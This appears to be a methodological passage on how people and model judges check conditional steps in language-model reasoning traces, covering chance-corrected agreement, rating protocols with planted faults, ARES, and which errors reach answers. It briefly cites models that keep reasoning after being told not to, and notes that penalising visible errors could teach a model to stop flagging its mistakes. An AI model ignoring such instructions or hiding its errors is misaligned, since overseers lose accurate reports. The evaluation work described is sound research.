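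The word "relevant" is ambiguous. Do and colleagues call a step relevant if it helps to solve the problem. By that standard, "If the freezer has a digital display, the ice cream was frozen at closing time" could well pass because the owner would like to know when the ice cream was last frozen, even though having a digital display is unrelated to whether it was frozen. The form should name both halves of the conditional: "Does having a digital display make it more likely, less likely or neither that the ice cream was frozen at closing time?"

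A text can also be relevant without containing an argument. Raters in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being told not to, scored each text's relevance from 1 to 5 and separately judged whether it contained explicit reasoning. They could therefore record that a remark was on topic but without any inference.

### Scales and raters

Probabilities suit a scale from 0 to 100, while the strength of a reason is easier to rate on a few labelled levels. Examples help raters use either scale consistently. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) anchored a 100-point coherence scale with sample traces scored 90, 60 and 35. However, its rating form also showed the category the researchers had assigned to each trace, which gave raters a strong hint.

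Rating scales with more levels lead to more small disagreements. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge gave exactly the same score as a panel of experts 66.7% of the time on a five-level scale. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that corrects for chance and counts small differences less than large ones. The second figure is more informative for graded ratings because the difference between a 4 and a 5 matters less than the difference between a 1 and a 5.

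The right raters depend on the question. Almost anyone can see that a yearly service doesn't make a café open on time, but a step about a child's kidney needs a physician to rate it. Even experts can disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes one model judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Researchers should therefore keep the individual ratings and choose the standard of comparison before they see the results.

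### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most steps simply because both call almost every step supported. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same 100 steps. Each calls 90 of them supported, and they agree on 86.

| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: supported | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Ana: unsupported | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both had approved 90% of steps at random, they would have agreed to approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and to reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% in all. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, compares their actual agreement with this figure:

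kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0. The low score is fair because Ben rejected only 3 of the 10 steps that Ana rejected, and rejected steps are the ones a checker most needs to find.

The same raw agreement can give a higher kappa when the labels are more evenly divided. If Ana and Ben had each approved half of the steps, 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports similar figures for people and a model judge who decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. They agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

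Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one label is very rare. Three experts who checked annotations for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". The researchers also reported a version of kappa that adjusts for this imbalance. With two labels, that version sets chance agreement at 50%, so it would give Ana and Ben 0.72 and hide their trouble with unsupported steps. It is better to include more faulty steps in the sample and report how often the raters agree on them.

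Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Some of that difference arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, rather than because kappa corrects for chance. A judge with "85% agreement" on this benchmark had a kappa of about 0.5.

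A judge can give the same verdicts every time and still be a poor judge. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was highly consistent across repeated runs, yet it favoured one of the two answer positions about 69% of the time, even after they balanced the order of the answers. A judge that approved every missing-link conditional would also be perfectly consistent.

### People, models and a checklist

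*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from people and models on the same conditionals and used a model judge to grade the models' reasoning. The study was about presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" takes for granted that Jack has a wetsuit, or perhaps only that he has one if he dives. Linguists disagree about how listeners choose between these readings.

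The researchers started with 30 things a person might have, such as a wetsuit, a brother or a smartphone. For each, they wrote three conditionals, whose antecedents were relevant, somewhat relevant and irrelevant. For the wetsuit, the antecedents were that the person was a scuba diver, liked swimming and liked coffee. Thirty people first rated how likely various kinds of people were to have each thing, which confirmed that the 90 conditionals covered a range of probabilities.

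Another 120 people read all 90 conditionals and rated, from 0 to 7, how likely it was that the person had the possession. Half of them also saw a background detail, such as that Jack is from Ottawa. Without that detail, the estimated average rating for unlikely possessions was 5.0 after a relevant antecedent and 3.9 after an irrelevant one. For likely possessions, the difference was smaller, 5.3 against 5.0. People therefore used both relevance and general knowledge.

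Four models answered the same questions and wrote out their reasoning. To grade it, a linguist drafted yes-or-no questions, a language model helped expand the list, and the researchers refined it. The questions included whether the reasoning considers how relevant the antecedent is to the presupposition, and whether the final rating fits the reasoning. The checklist had 52 questions for items without a background detail and 59 for items with one. A Claude Haiku model answered every checklist question for each response, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. The table gives the results for items with the background detail.

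| Model | Average rating, relevant antecedent | Average rating, irrelevant antecedent | Rank correlation with people | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.00 | 5.73 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.87 | 0.26 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 6.17 | Not significant | 63% |

The small models' ratings matched people's most closely, but their reasoning scored worst on the checklist. Azin and colleagues suggest that these models reproduce human ratings through surface associations between words. They acknowledge that the large models may just be better at putting their reasoning into words.

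The underlying theory offers another explanation. As Azin and colleagues describe it, listeners who see no link between the antecedent and the presupposition tend to take the presupposition as true outright. A trustworthy speaker who says "If Sara likes coffee, she will bring her wetsuit" must think that Sara has a wetsuit. An irrelevant antecedent should then raise the rating, as it did for GPT-5 and Gemini but not for people. Since these models' ratings fit the theory, it is less surprising that they also did well on a checklist drawn from it.

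The finding is also based on only four models, two small and two large, and even the best correlation with people's ratings is weak. The study's text describes the background detail as helpful, but checklist scores were generally lower with it than without it, partly because every model did poorly on the questions about using that detail.

To test the judge, two doctoral students in linguistics answered 1,992 of the checklist questions. They agreed with each other 89% of the time and with the judge 79.46% of the time. Azin and colleagues don't report kappa, but we can estimate it from their scores, which imply that the judge answered "yes" about 56% of the time. If the students answered "yes" equally often, kappa was roughly 0.78 between the students and 0.58 between the students and the judge. The judge is probably good enough to separate scores of 40% and 60%, but not to reliably answer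 a single question about a single trace.

The study doesn't measure support, because whether Sara has a wetsuit is a separate question from whether liking coffee is a reason to bring the wetsuit. But a check of support should include presuppositions, since they can be unstated premises. "If the power failed, the freezer's backup battery kept the ice cream cold" assumes that the freezer has a backup battery. If the owner never mentioned one, the checker should list that assumption as a missing premise.

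### Missing steps and a confident tone

Raters notice errors in a text more easily than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short moral scenario, a model's reasoning about the scenario and a verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an essential step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

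| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average trust in the model (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Essential step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some workers may have found the removed step too obvious to need stating, just as most readers of step (1) don't need to be told how freezers work. But workers who excuse omissions this way would also accept step (4), which leaves out the thermostat, and step (5), which leaves out its rule.

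Tone also affected the ratings, though it should not have. The researchers rewrote some of the reasoning to sound confident, with phrases like "it is evident that", and some to sound hedged, with words like "might". Workers reported an error in 40.5% of confident versions, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their trust in the model hardly changed. These averages seem to include the sound reasoning, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden some errors.

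Model judges share the weakness for omissions. Six models that can read images caught 30% to 68% of the removed steps, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt for the model judge | Removed steps caught | Sound reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Question about omissions only | 90% | 50% |

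The list of error types is the best of these prompts. A judge that looks only for omissions finds them in half of the sound traces, probably because nearly every argument leaves something out.

Mittal and Arike found a similar leniency in maths. They deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle part of sound solutions and had judges rate how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the three judges still gave average scores of about 3. GPT-4.1's average fell from 2.95 to 2.17 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps.

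### Arguments that change the rating

The model's own justification can change a rating without giving any new evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) picked one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 everyday questions. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from 17 models, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the averages for the half of the questions that concern social situations.

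| Argument shown | People: right answers | People: wrong answers | People: difference | OpenAI models: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

People and models distinguished right answers from wrong ones best when they saw no argument. Showing them arguments for both sides didn't restore the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers. People's ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, which could explain part of the change. But the same models rated every version, and their ratings shifted in much the same way.

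An argument for a right answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. A careful defence of step (1) might therefore make a person trust that step less, and a weak defence of step (3) might make that step look better.

Seeing a trace can also help a strong judge, but it has a drawback. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge another model's answers to factual questions, with and without seeing that model's reasoning. We calculated the following rates from their results.

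| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without / with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 86% | 16% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% / 8% | 9% / 44% |

The weak judge accepted almost any argument, while the strong judge found mistakes in the reasoning but also rejected many right answers. Rejecting right answers matters less when the task is to rate the reasoning itself, since a right answer can follow a bad argument. But all the judges accepted more wrong answers when a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning.

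Explanations are more useful for predicting what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people and model judges guessed a model's answer to a follow-up question, then guessed again after reading its explanation. The explanations made the guesses more accurate. This two-stage design also suits conditional steps and fits the earlier advice to judge a step with and without its added premises.

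### When raters approve but don't agree

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, asked nine models to fill in the steps between causes and effects that people mentioned in online arguments about climate change. Each link in the resulting chains amounts to a conditional step. One chain runs from rich countries to waste, then to methane from landfills, the build-up of greenhouse gases and climate change.

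Ten students judged 36 chains, with four students per chain. By majority vote, every link was causal in 27 chains, and 24 chains were coherent. Allein and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the chains were good. But the students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.084 on causality and 0.035 on coherence. This is barely above chance, so the majority votes are weak evidence about any particular chain.

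When asked to judge the causal links they had written, the models usually confirmed them, but they also answered "yes" about half the time when the researchers swapped cause and effect. Rewording "Does X cause Y?" as "Is Y caused by X?" also changed many answers, especially for swapped pairs. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on associations between words rather than on causal reasoning.

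That conclusion is only partly secure, because some causal links run in both directions, as when melting ice causes warming and warming melts ice. The students' approval doesn't contradict the conclusion, since a model that works by association can still write a sensible chain. The swapped question is still an easy way to check a judge. For example, a judge that accepts that a power cut softens ice cream should not also accept that soft ice cream causes power cuts.

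### A rating protocol with planted steps

These results suggest the following procedure for people and model judges alike:

1. Show the antecedent, the consequent and the premise set in neutral wording. Hide the model's justification, the later steps and the final answer.
2. Ask for P(B|A): "Suppose the power was out for six hours. How likely is it that the ice cream softened?" Ask for P(B|not-A) on a separate page or in a separate prompt.
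3. Ask whether the antecedent is a reason for the consequent, a reason against it or neither, and how strong a reason it is.
4. Ask whether the step needs an unstated premise or omits a possible case. Raters who say yes must write it down, and someone else decides whether the gap matters.
5. Show the model's justification, ask for P(B|A) again and keep both ratings.

To test the procedure, researchers need to mix in some steps with known faults, without labeling them. They can create a step with a missing link by pairing an antecedent with a consequent that is on the same topic and likely anyway, as in "If the freezer has a digital display, the ice cream in it is frozen." Each faulty step should be matched with a sound one whose consequent is equally likely. Otherwise a judge could pass the test by judging only how likely the consequent is. The test should also include reversed conditionals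 and incomplete lists of cases, because a judge may catch one kind of fault and miss another.

Counting misses and false alarms separately is important because judges with similar raw agreement can make different kinds of errors. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared model judges with people on samples containing roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. On one sample of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human rater 82.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 80.4% of the time. But GPT-5.2 was too strict, with 12 false alarms and 6 misses, while Grok was too lenient, with 6 false alarms and 14 misses.

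Even a fairly good judge can produce mostly false alarms on real traces. Suppose it catches 30 of 40 planted missing links (75%) and wrongly flags 8 of 40 sound steps (20%). If 100 of the next 1,000 steps have missing links, it will catch about 75 of them and wrongly flag about 180 of the other 900. Only about 29% of the flagged steps will be faulty, so a person needs to check them before anyone acts on the result.

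Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include real steps on which several people independently agreed. The result applies only to the judge and the kind of text tested. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compared human and machine reports on humanitarian emergencies, one judge's kappa fell from 0.762 on professionals' reports to 0.470 on machine reports. A judge that does well on textbook arguments therefore needs another test before it rates reasoning traces.

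## Combining the checks into a verdict on a whole chain

A checker who has tested every step of a trace still has to decide what the results mean for the answer. Some checks cost far more than others, and some only make sense once others are done. This order works for most conditional steps:

1. Locate the step. Write it out as "if A, then B" and list its premises and any suppositions in force. Make sure that A is consistent with the premises, and note which later steps rely on the conditional.
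2. Test entailment. Suppose A, and find out whether B follows or how likely it is. If the step fails, search the rest of the trace for a missing premise before recording a failure.
3. Test relevance. Ask how likely B would be without A, or run the solver again without A.
4. Judge the warrant if neither test settles the matter, for example because the step gives advice. Write out the rule behind the step and look for exceptions.
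5. Send the step to people if checkers disagree about it, or if the verdict depends on something only an expert can confirm.

The relevance test is worth running even on a step that has failed the entailment test, because the result suggests how to repair the step. Step (2) of the café trace has a positive ΔP, so the model could weaken it to the claim that soft ice cream makes a power cut more likely. If ΔP were zero, the model would need a different reason.

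| Step | Does the consequent follow? | Does the antecedent matter? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power cut, so soft ice cream | Probably (0.90) | Yes (ΔP = 0.80) | Supported | The café's experience of earlier cuts backs the unstated rule about freezers |
| 2. Soft ice cream, so power cut | No (0.32) | Yes (ΔP about 0.3) | Unsupported | It reverses step (1), and another cause is twice as likely |
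| 3. Yearly service, so opened on time | Probably (0.98) | No (ΔP = 0) | Unlinked and unused | The café opens on time with or without the service |
| 4. Power cut or open door | No | Yes | Unsupported and unused | It omits the thermostat, and the trace never works through the cases |
| 5. Throw the ice cream away | Unknown | Yes | Undecidable | The advice depends on how long the ice cream was soft |

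The model answered that there had been a long power cut. That answer depends on step (2), so it is unsupported too. The owner should hear that a power cut is possible, but the door and the thermostat also need checking.

The share of supported steps would be a poor summary of this trace. Only one of the five steps is supported, and deleting steps (3) and (4) would raise the share to one in three without making the answer any more reliable.

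### What each verdict calls for

An unsupported step needs correcting, along with anything that relies on it. An unlinked step can stay as long as nothing in the chain depends on its antecedent being a reason for its consequent. "Unused" describes a step's place in the argument rather than its quality, so it appears in the table alongside other labels. An unused step doesn't affect the verdict on the answer, at least as far as the written argument goes.

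When a step is undecidable, the checker should name the missing fact and who could supply it. If it instead marked step (5) as unsupported, the owner might conclude that the ice cream was safe to sell, when the advice to throw it away could well be right. Here the missing fact is how long the ice cream was soft, which the owner might be able to find out from a temperature log.

Many automatic evaluators don't distinguish between these labels. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, had GPT-4o insert irrelevant but true steps into sound solutions to grade-school maths problems, then measured what share of the inserted steps each evaluator kept. ReasonEval 34B kept 3%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B kept 97%, compared with 95% of the original steps. The Qwen evaluator is designed to find incorrect steps, and the inserted steps were correct, so a good score from it is no evidence that a step was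 needed.

Labelling an apparently unnecessary step is safer than deleting it. When Lee and Yu removed the steps that seemed to make little progress, answer accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. They suggest that some of these steps hold the argument together. Merging the low-progress steps into neighbouring ones recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### How uncertainty builds up

If each of five steps has a 0.9 probability of holding, given that all the steps before it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For 20 such steps, it is about 0.12.

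Solutions written by people show the same effect. In the logic problems that Ansari and Liza checked, about 18% of steps did not follow from the premises their writers cited, but only 202 of 386 solutions (52%) met the full standard. That standard required every translated step to follow and the solution to establish the right answer. Most steps that failed did so only because the writer did not cite a needed premise, so the share of solutions with bad reasoning was well below 48%.

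The condition "given that all the steps before it hold" is essential. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that confidence scores can be perfectly accurate for individual steps while their product is wrong for the whole chain. For example, if two steps each succeed half the time, the product of their scores is 0.25. But the true probability that both succeed is 0.5 if they always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

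If five steps each have a 0.9 probability of holding, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.59, which is usually too low when steps share a doubtful premise, because those steps tend to fail together. The final answer may also be more likely to be correct than all five steps are to hold, because a chain with a bad step can still reach the right answer.

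Linking conditionals end to end causes a different problem, because C can be unlikely given A even when P(B|A) and P(C|B) are both 0.9. Suppose a café's freezer is off (B) on 100 nights in 1,000, and its ice cream softens (C) on 90 of those 100. On ten of the 1,000 nights, the owner plans to defrost the freezer (A) and moves the ice cream to a neighbour's, where it stays frozen. The owner remembers to switch the freezer off on nine of those ten nights.

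- If the owner plans to defrost the freezer (A), it will be off (B), with a probability of 0.9.
- If the freezer is off (B), the ice cream will soften (C), with a probability of 0.9.
- If the owner plans to defrost the freezer (A), the ice cream will soften (C), with a probability of zero, because it is safe at the neighbour's.

The correct formula is:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not-B|A) × P(C|A and not-B)

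The calculation of P(C|A) uses P(C|A and B), whereas the chain gives only P(C|B). The two are equal if A makes no further difference to C given B. In that case, if P(B|A) and P(C|B) are both 0.9, P(C|A) is at least 0.81. To avoid using the wrong probability, the checker can keep the first antecedent in the second question and ask, "Suppose the owner planned to defrost the freezer and switched it off. How likely is it that the ice cream softened?" A solver won't detect the mistake, because it treats the steps as material conditionals, which can always be chained.

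### Judging each step only on sound premises

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, developed a method called ARES that carries doubts about early steps forward to later ones:

1. Start with the statements in the question. Keep each one with a probability that reflects how far the checker trusts it, which is usually 1.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability that the statements kept so far entail the next step.
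3. Keep the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the trace, then repeat the whole process many times.

A step's score is the average of its estimates over all runs. Suppose the model gives step (2) of the café trace a probability of 0.32, and the trace continues, "The power was out, so the oven clock will be flashing." That inference might get an estimate of 0.95 when step (2) is among the premises and 0.05 when it isn't. Its score is then 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.05, or about 0.34, even though the inference is good.

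For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. This guarantee covers only the error from choosing premises at random. If the language model wrongly treats soft ice cream as proof of a power cut, extra runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

You et al. tested ARES on artificial puzzles, among other material. In one puzzle, the trace correctly derives AZ, uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, and then uses a real rule to get from SG to C6. A model judge that rated the whole chain at once gave the last step 1.00, presumably because C6 follows from SG. ARES gave that step 0.00 because it had already dropped SG.

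The table compares ARES with two simpler methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. The scores are F1, averaged so that sound and unsound steps count equally.

| Test material | ARES | Each step against all earlier text | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long model traces) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (artificial rule puzzles) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
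| CaptainCookRecipes (recipe steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

ARES did much better on the last two sets, where You and colleagues removed a rule or an ingredient so that one error spread to later steps. It had little or no advantage over the better of the simpler methods on the first two sets. You and colleagues explain that errors spread less in natural traces, and that annotators don't always mark the later steps as wrong. With the small model Qwen3-4B, judging the whole chain at once beat ARES on PRMBench, 0.675 to 0.636. ARES's extra computation therefore seems most worthwhile for long chains in which each step builds on the last.

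ARES also needs adapting for conditional steps. Nothing in the café trace entails "Suppose the door was open all night", so ARES would probably drop that line, and "the floor would be wet" would lose its premise. Writing the two lines as a single conditional avoids this. ARES also doesn't test relevance, so step (3) could get a high score from a model that assigns a high probability to cafés opening on time.

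### When most flags are false alarms

As the example with planted missing links showed, even a fairly good checker can raise mostly false alarms when bad steps are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are unsupported, and a checker catches 75% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then flags 165 steps, of which only 75, or about 45%, are unsupported.

If we add a second checker of the same quality, we can accept only the flags that both checkers raise, which reduces false alarms but misses more bad steps. Accepting a flag from either checker has the opposite effect.

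| Rule for accepting a flag | Unsupported steps flagged (of 100) | Other steps flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 75 | 90 | 45% |
| Both of two independent checkers | 56 | 9 | 86% |
| Either of two independent checkers | 94 | 171 | 35% |
| Both of two checkers with similar errors | 65 | 45 | 59% |

The second row assumes that the checkers' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Two language models that learned from similar text may well be misled by the same sentences. In the last row, the second checker repeats half of the first one's false alarms and catches 65 of the 75 bad steps that the first one catches. Each checker is as accurate as before, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 86% to 59%. The errors of a solver and a person are probably closer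 to independent than those of two prompts to the same model. Comparing both checkers' errors on a few hundred hand-labelled steps would show how much the errors overlap.

Requiring two flags to reject a step makes sense only when both checkers test for the same thing. In the café trace, step (2) fails the entailment test but passes the relevance test, and step (3) does the reverse. A rule that rejects a step only if it fails both tests would accept both steps.

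Requiring both flags also saves work, because the second checker needs to look only at the 165 steps that the first one flagged. If people review those steps instead, nearly half of the steps they read will be errors, compared with one in ten if they read the whole trace.

### Which errors reach the answer

Lee and colleagues found that most errors in reasoning models' traces were not connected to the answer by any written steps. The table compares some results for particular models and subjects with those overall figures.

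| Traces | Errors | Unused | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, overall | 8,134 | 79.6% | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition maths | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, competition maths | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, science | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, science (not a reasoning model) | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

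The overall percentages appear to be averages that give equal weight to each combination of model and subject. With every error weighted equally, 83% were unused and 11% contributed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3's results on science questions show that the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Reasoning models often leave many errors in approaches they try and abandon, while shorter, more direct traces contain fewer abandoned attempts.

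Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the unused errors by hand. The model had switched to a different strategy in 40% of these cases, corrected itself in 33%, and rejected the assumption behind the error in 10%. Another 7% were irrelevant facts, and in the last 10% the software had missed a link.

The share of unused errors seems fairly reliable, but the split among the rest is less so. When GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's maths traces, the share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that contributed to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

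*ARBOR*, a paper from October 2026, instead examines which faults accompany wrong answers. A language model labels what each step does, and a program uses the labels to track what the trace has established and check whether each new result follows. The main results cover 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

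Unsupported deductions had the strongest association with wrong answers. After allowing for the task and the length of the trace, the odds of a wrong answer were 4.68 times as high in traces that contained one. The odds were lower in traces with repetition (odds ratio 0.45) and in traces that abandoned a promising line of reasoning too early (0.57).

The odds ratio of 4.68 is partly true by definition, because the category includes committing to an answer that contradicts the task or the established results. A fairer figure is 2.90, for results that the trace's earlier findings don't permit. If 20% of comparable traces without such a result end in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.90 means that about 42% of traces with one do. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain the association, since the ratio was higher (4.57) when the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

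| | Logic puzzles | 24 Game | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these errors on the path to the answer | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| Wrong answers with one on their path | 35% | 65% | 79% |
| Correct answers with one on their path | 15% | 1% | 13% |

These results fit those from ReasoningFlow. Few of the errors reach the answer, but a long trace can contain several errors, so a single one is often enough to explain a wrong answer. The model's own checks caught only 5% of these errors in the logic puzzles, 24% in the 24 Game and 31% in the planning problems. The model never checked 40% to 59% of them.

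A checker with limited time should therefore start from the answer and work backwards through its premises. In the café trace, this leads directly to step (2). The evidence from ARBOR comes from one family of models and from tasks with exact rules, so the percentages may not apply to medical or legal questions.

### When an unused error still matters

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer can usually ignore errors in steps the answer doesn't depend on, but an auditor studying how the model reasons and what could go wrong in future often needs to consider them.

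One reason is that people may act on any part of a trace. The café owner might read step (3) and book a service, hoping to open on time, even though the model's answer never relied on that step. In a medical trace, a wrong dose in an abandoned line of reasoning could harm a patient if a nurse copied it.

An error that is harmless in one trace may determine the answer in another. If a model often reverses conditionals, whether a particular reversal affects the answer depends partly on luck. An auditor estimating how often a model makes such errors should therefore count them all, and report separately how many affected an answer.

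Errors can also affect the answer by removing an alternative. Suppose the café model had written, "The floor is dry, so the thermostat is working," and never mentioned the thermostat again. The final answer might not cite that line, but the model would have stopped considering a possible cause for a bad reason. *ARBOR* found that Qwen3-8B never returned to 79% of the possibilities it had wrongly rejected in the logic puzzles, 82% in the 24 Game and 98.5% in the planning problems. Traces with a wrongful rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer, so the model often found another route. There would be fewer other routes in a diagnosis with only three possible causes.

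"Unused" also describes only a step's role in the written argument. The earlier comparison with attention-blocking showed that written links are a poor guide to what influenced the model, so an auditor who needs to rule out an influence has to delete the step and rerun the model.

Errors that the model later corrects deserve more lenient treatment. When Lee and colleagues looked at steps that a model had explicitly corrected soon afterwards, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. Penalising every wrong step in training could discourage these corrections, because a model that never flagged its mistakes would have fewer visible errors.
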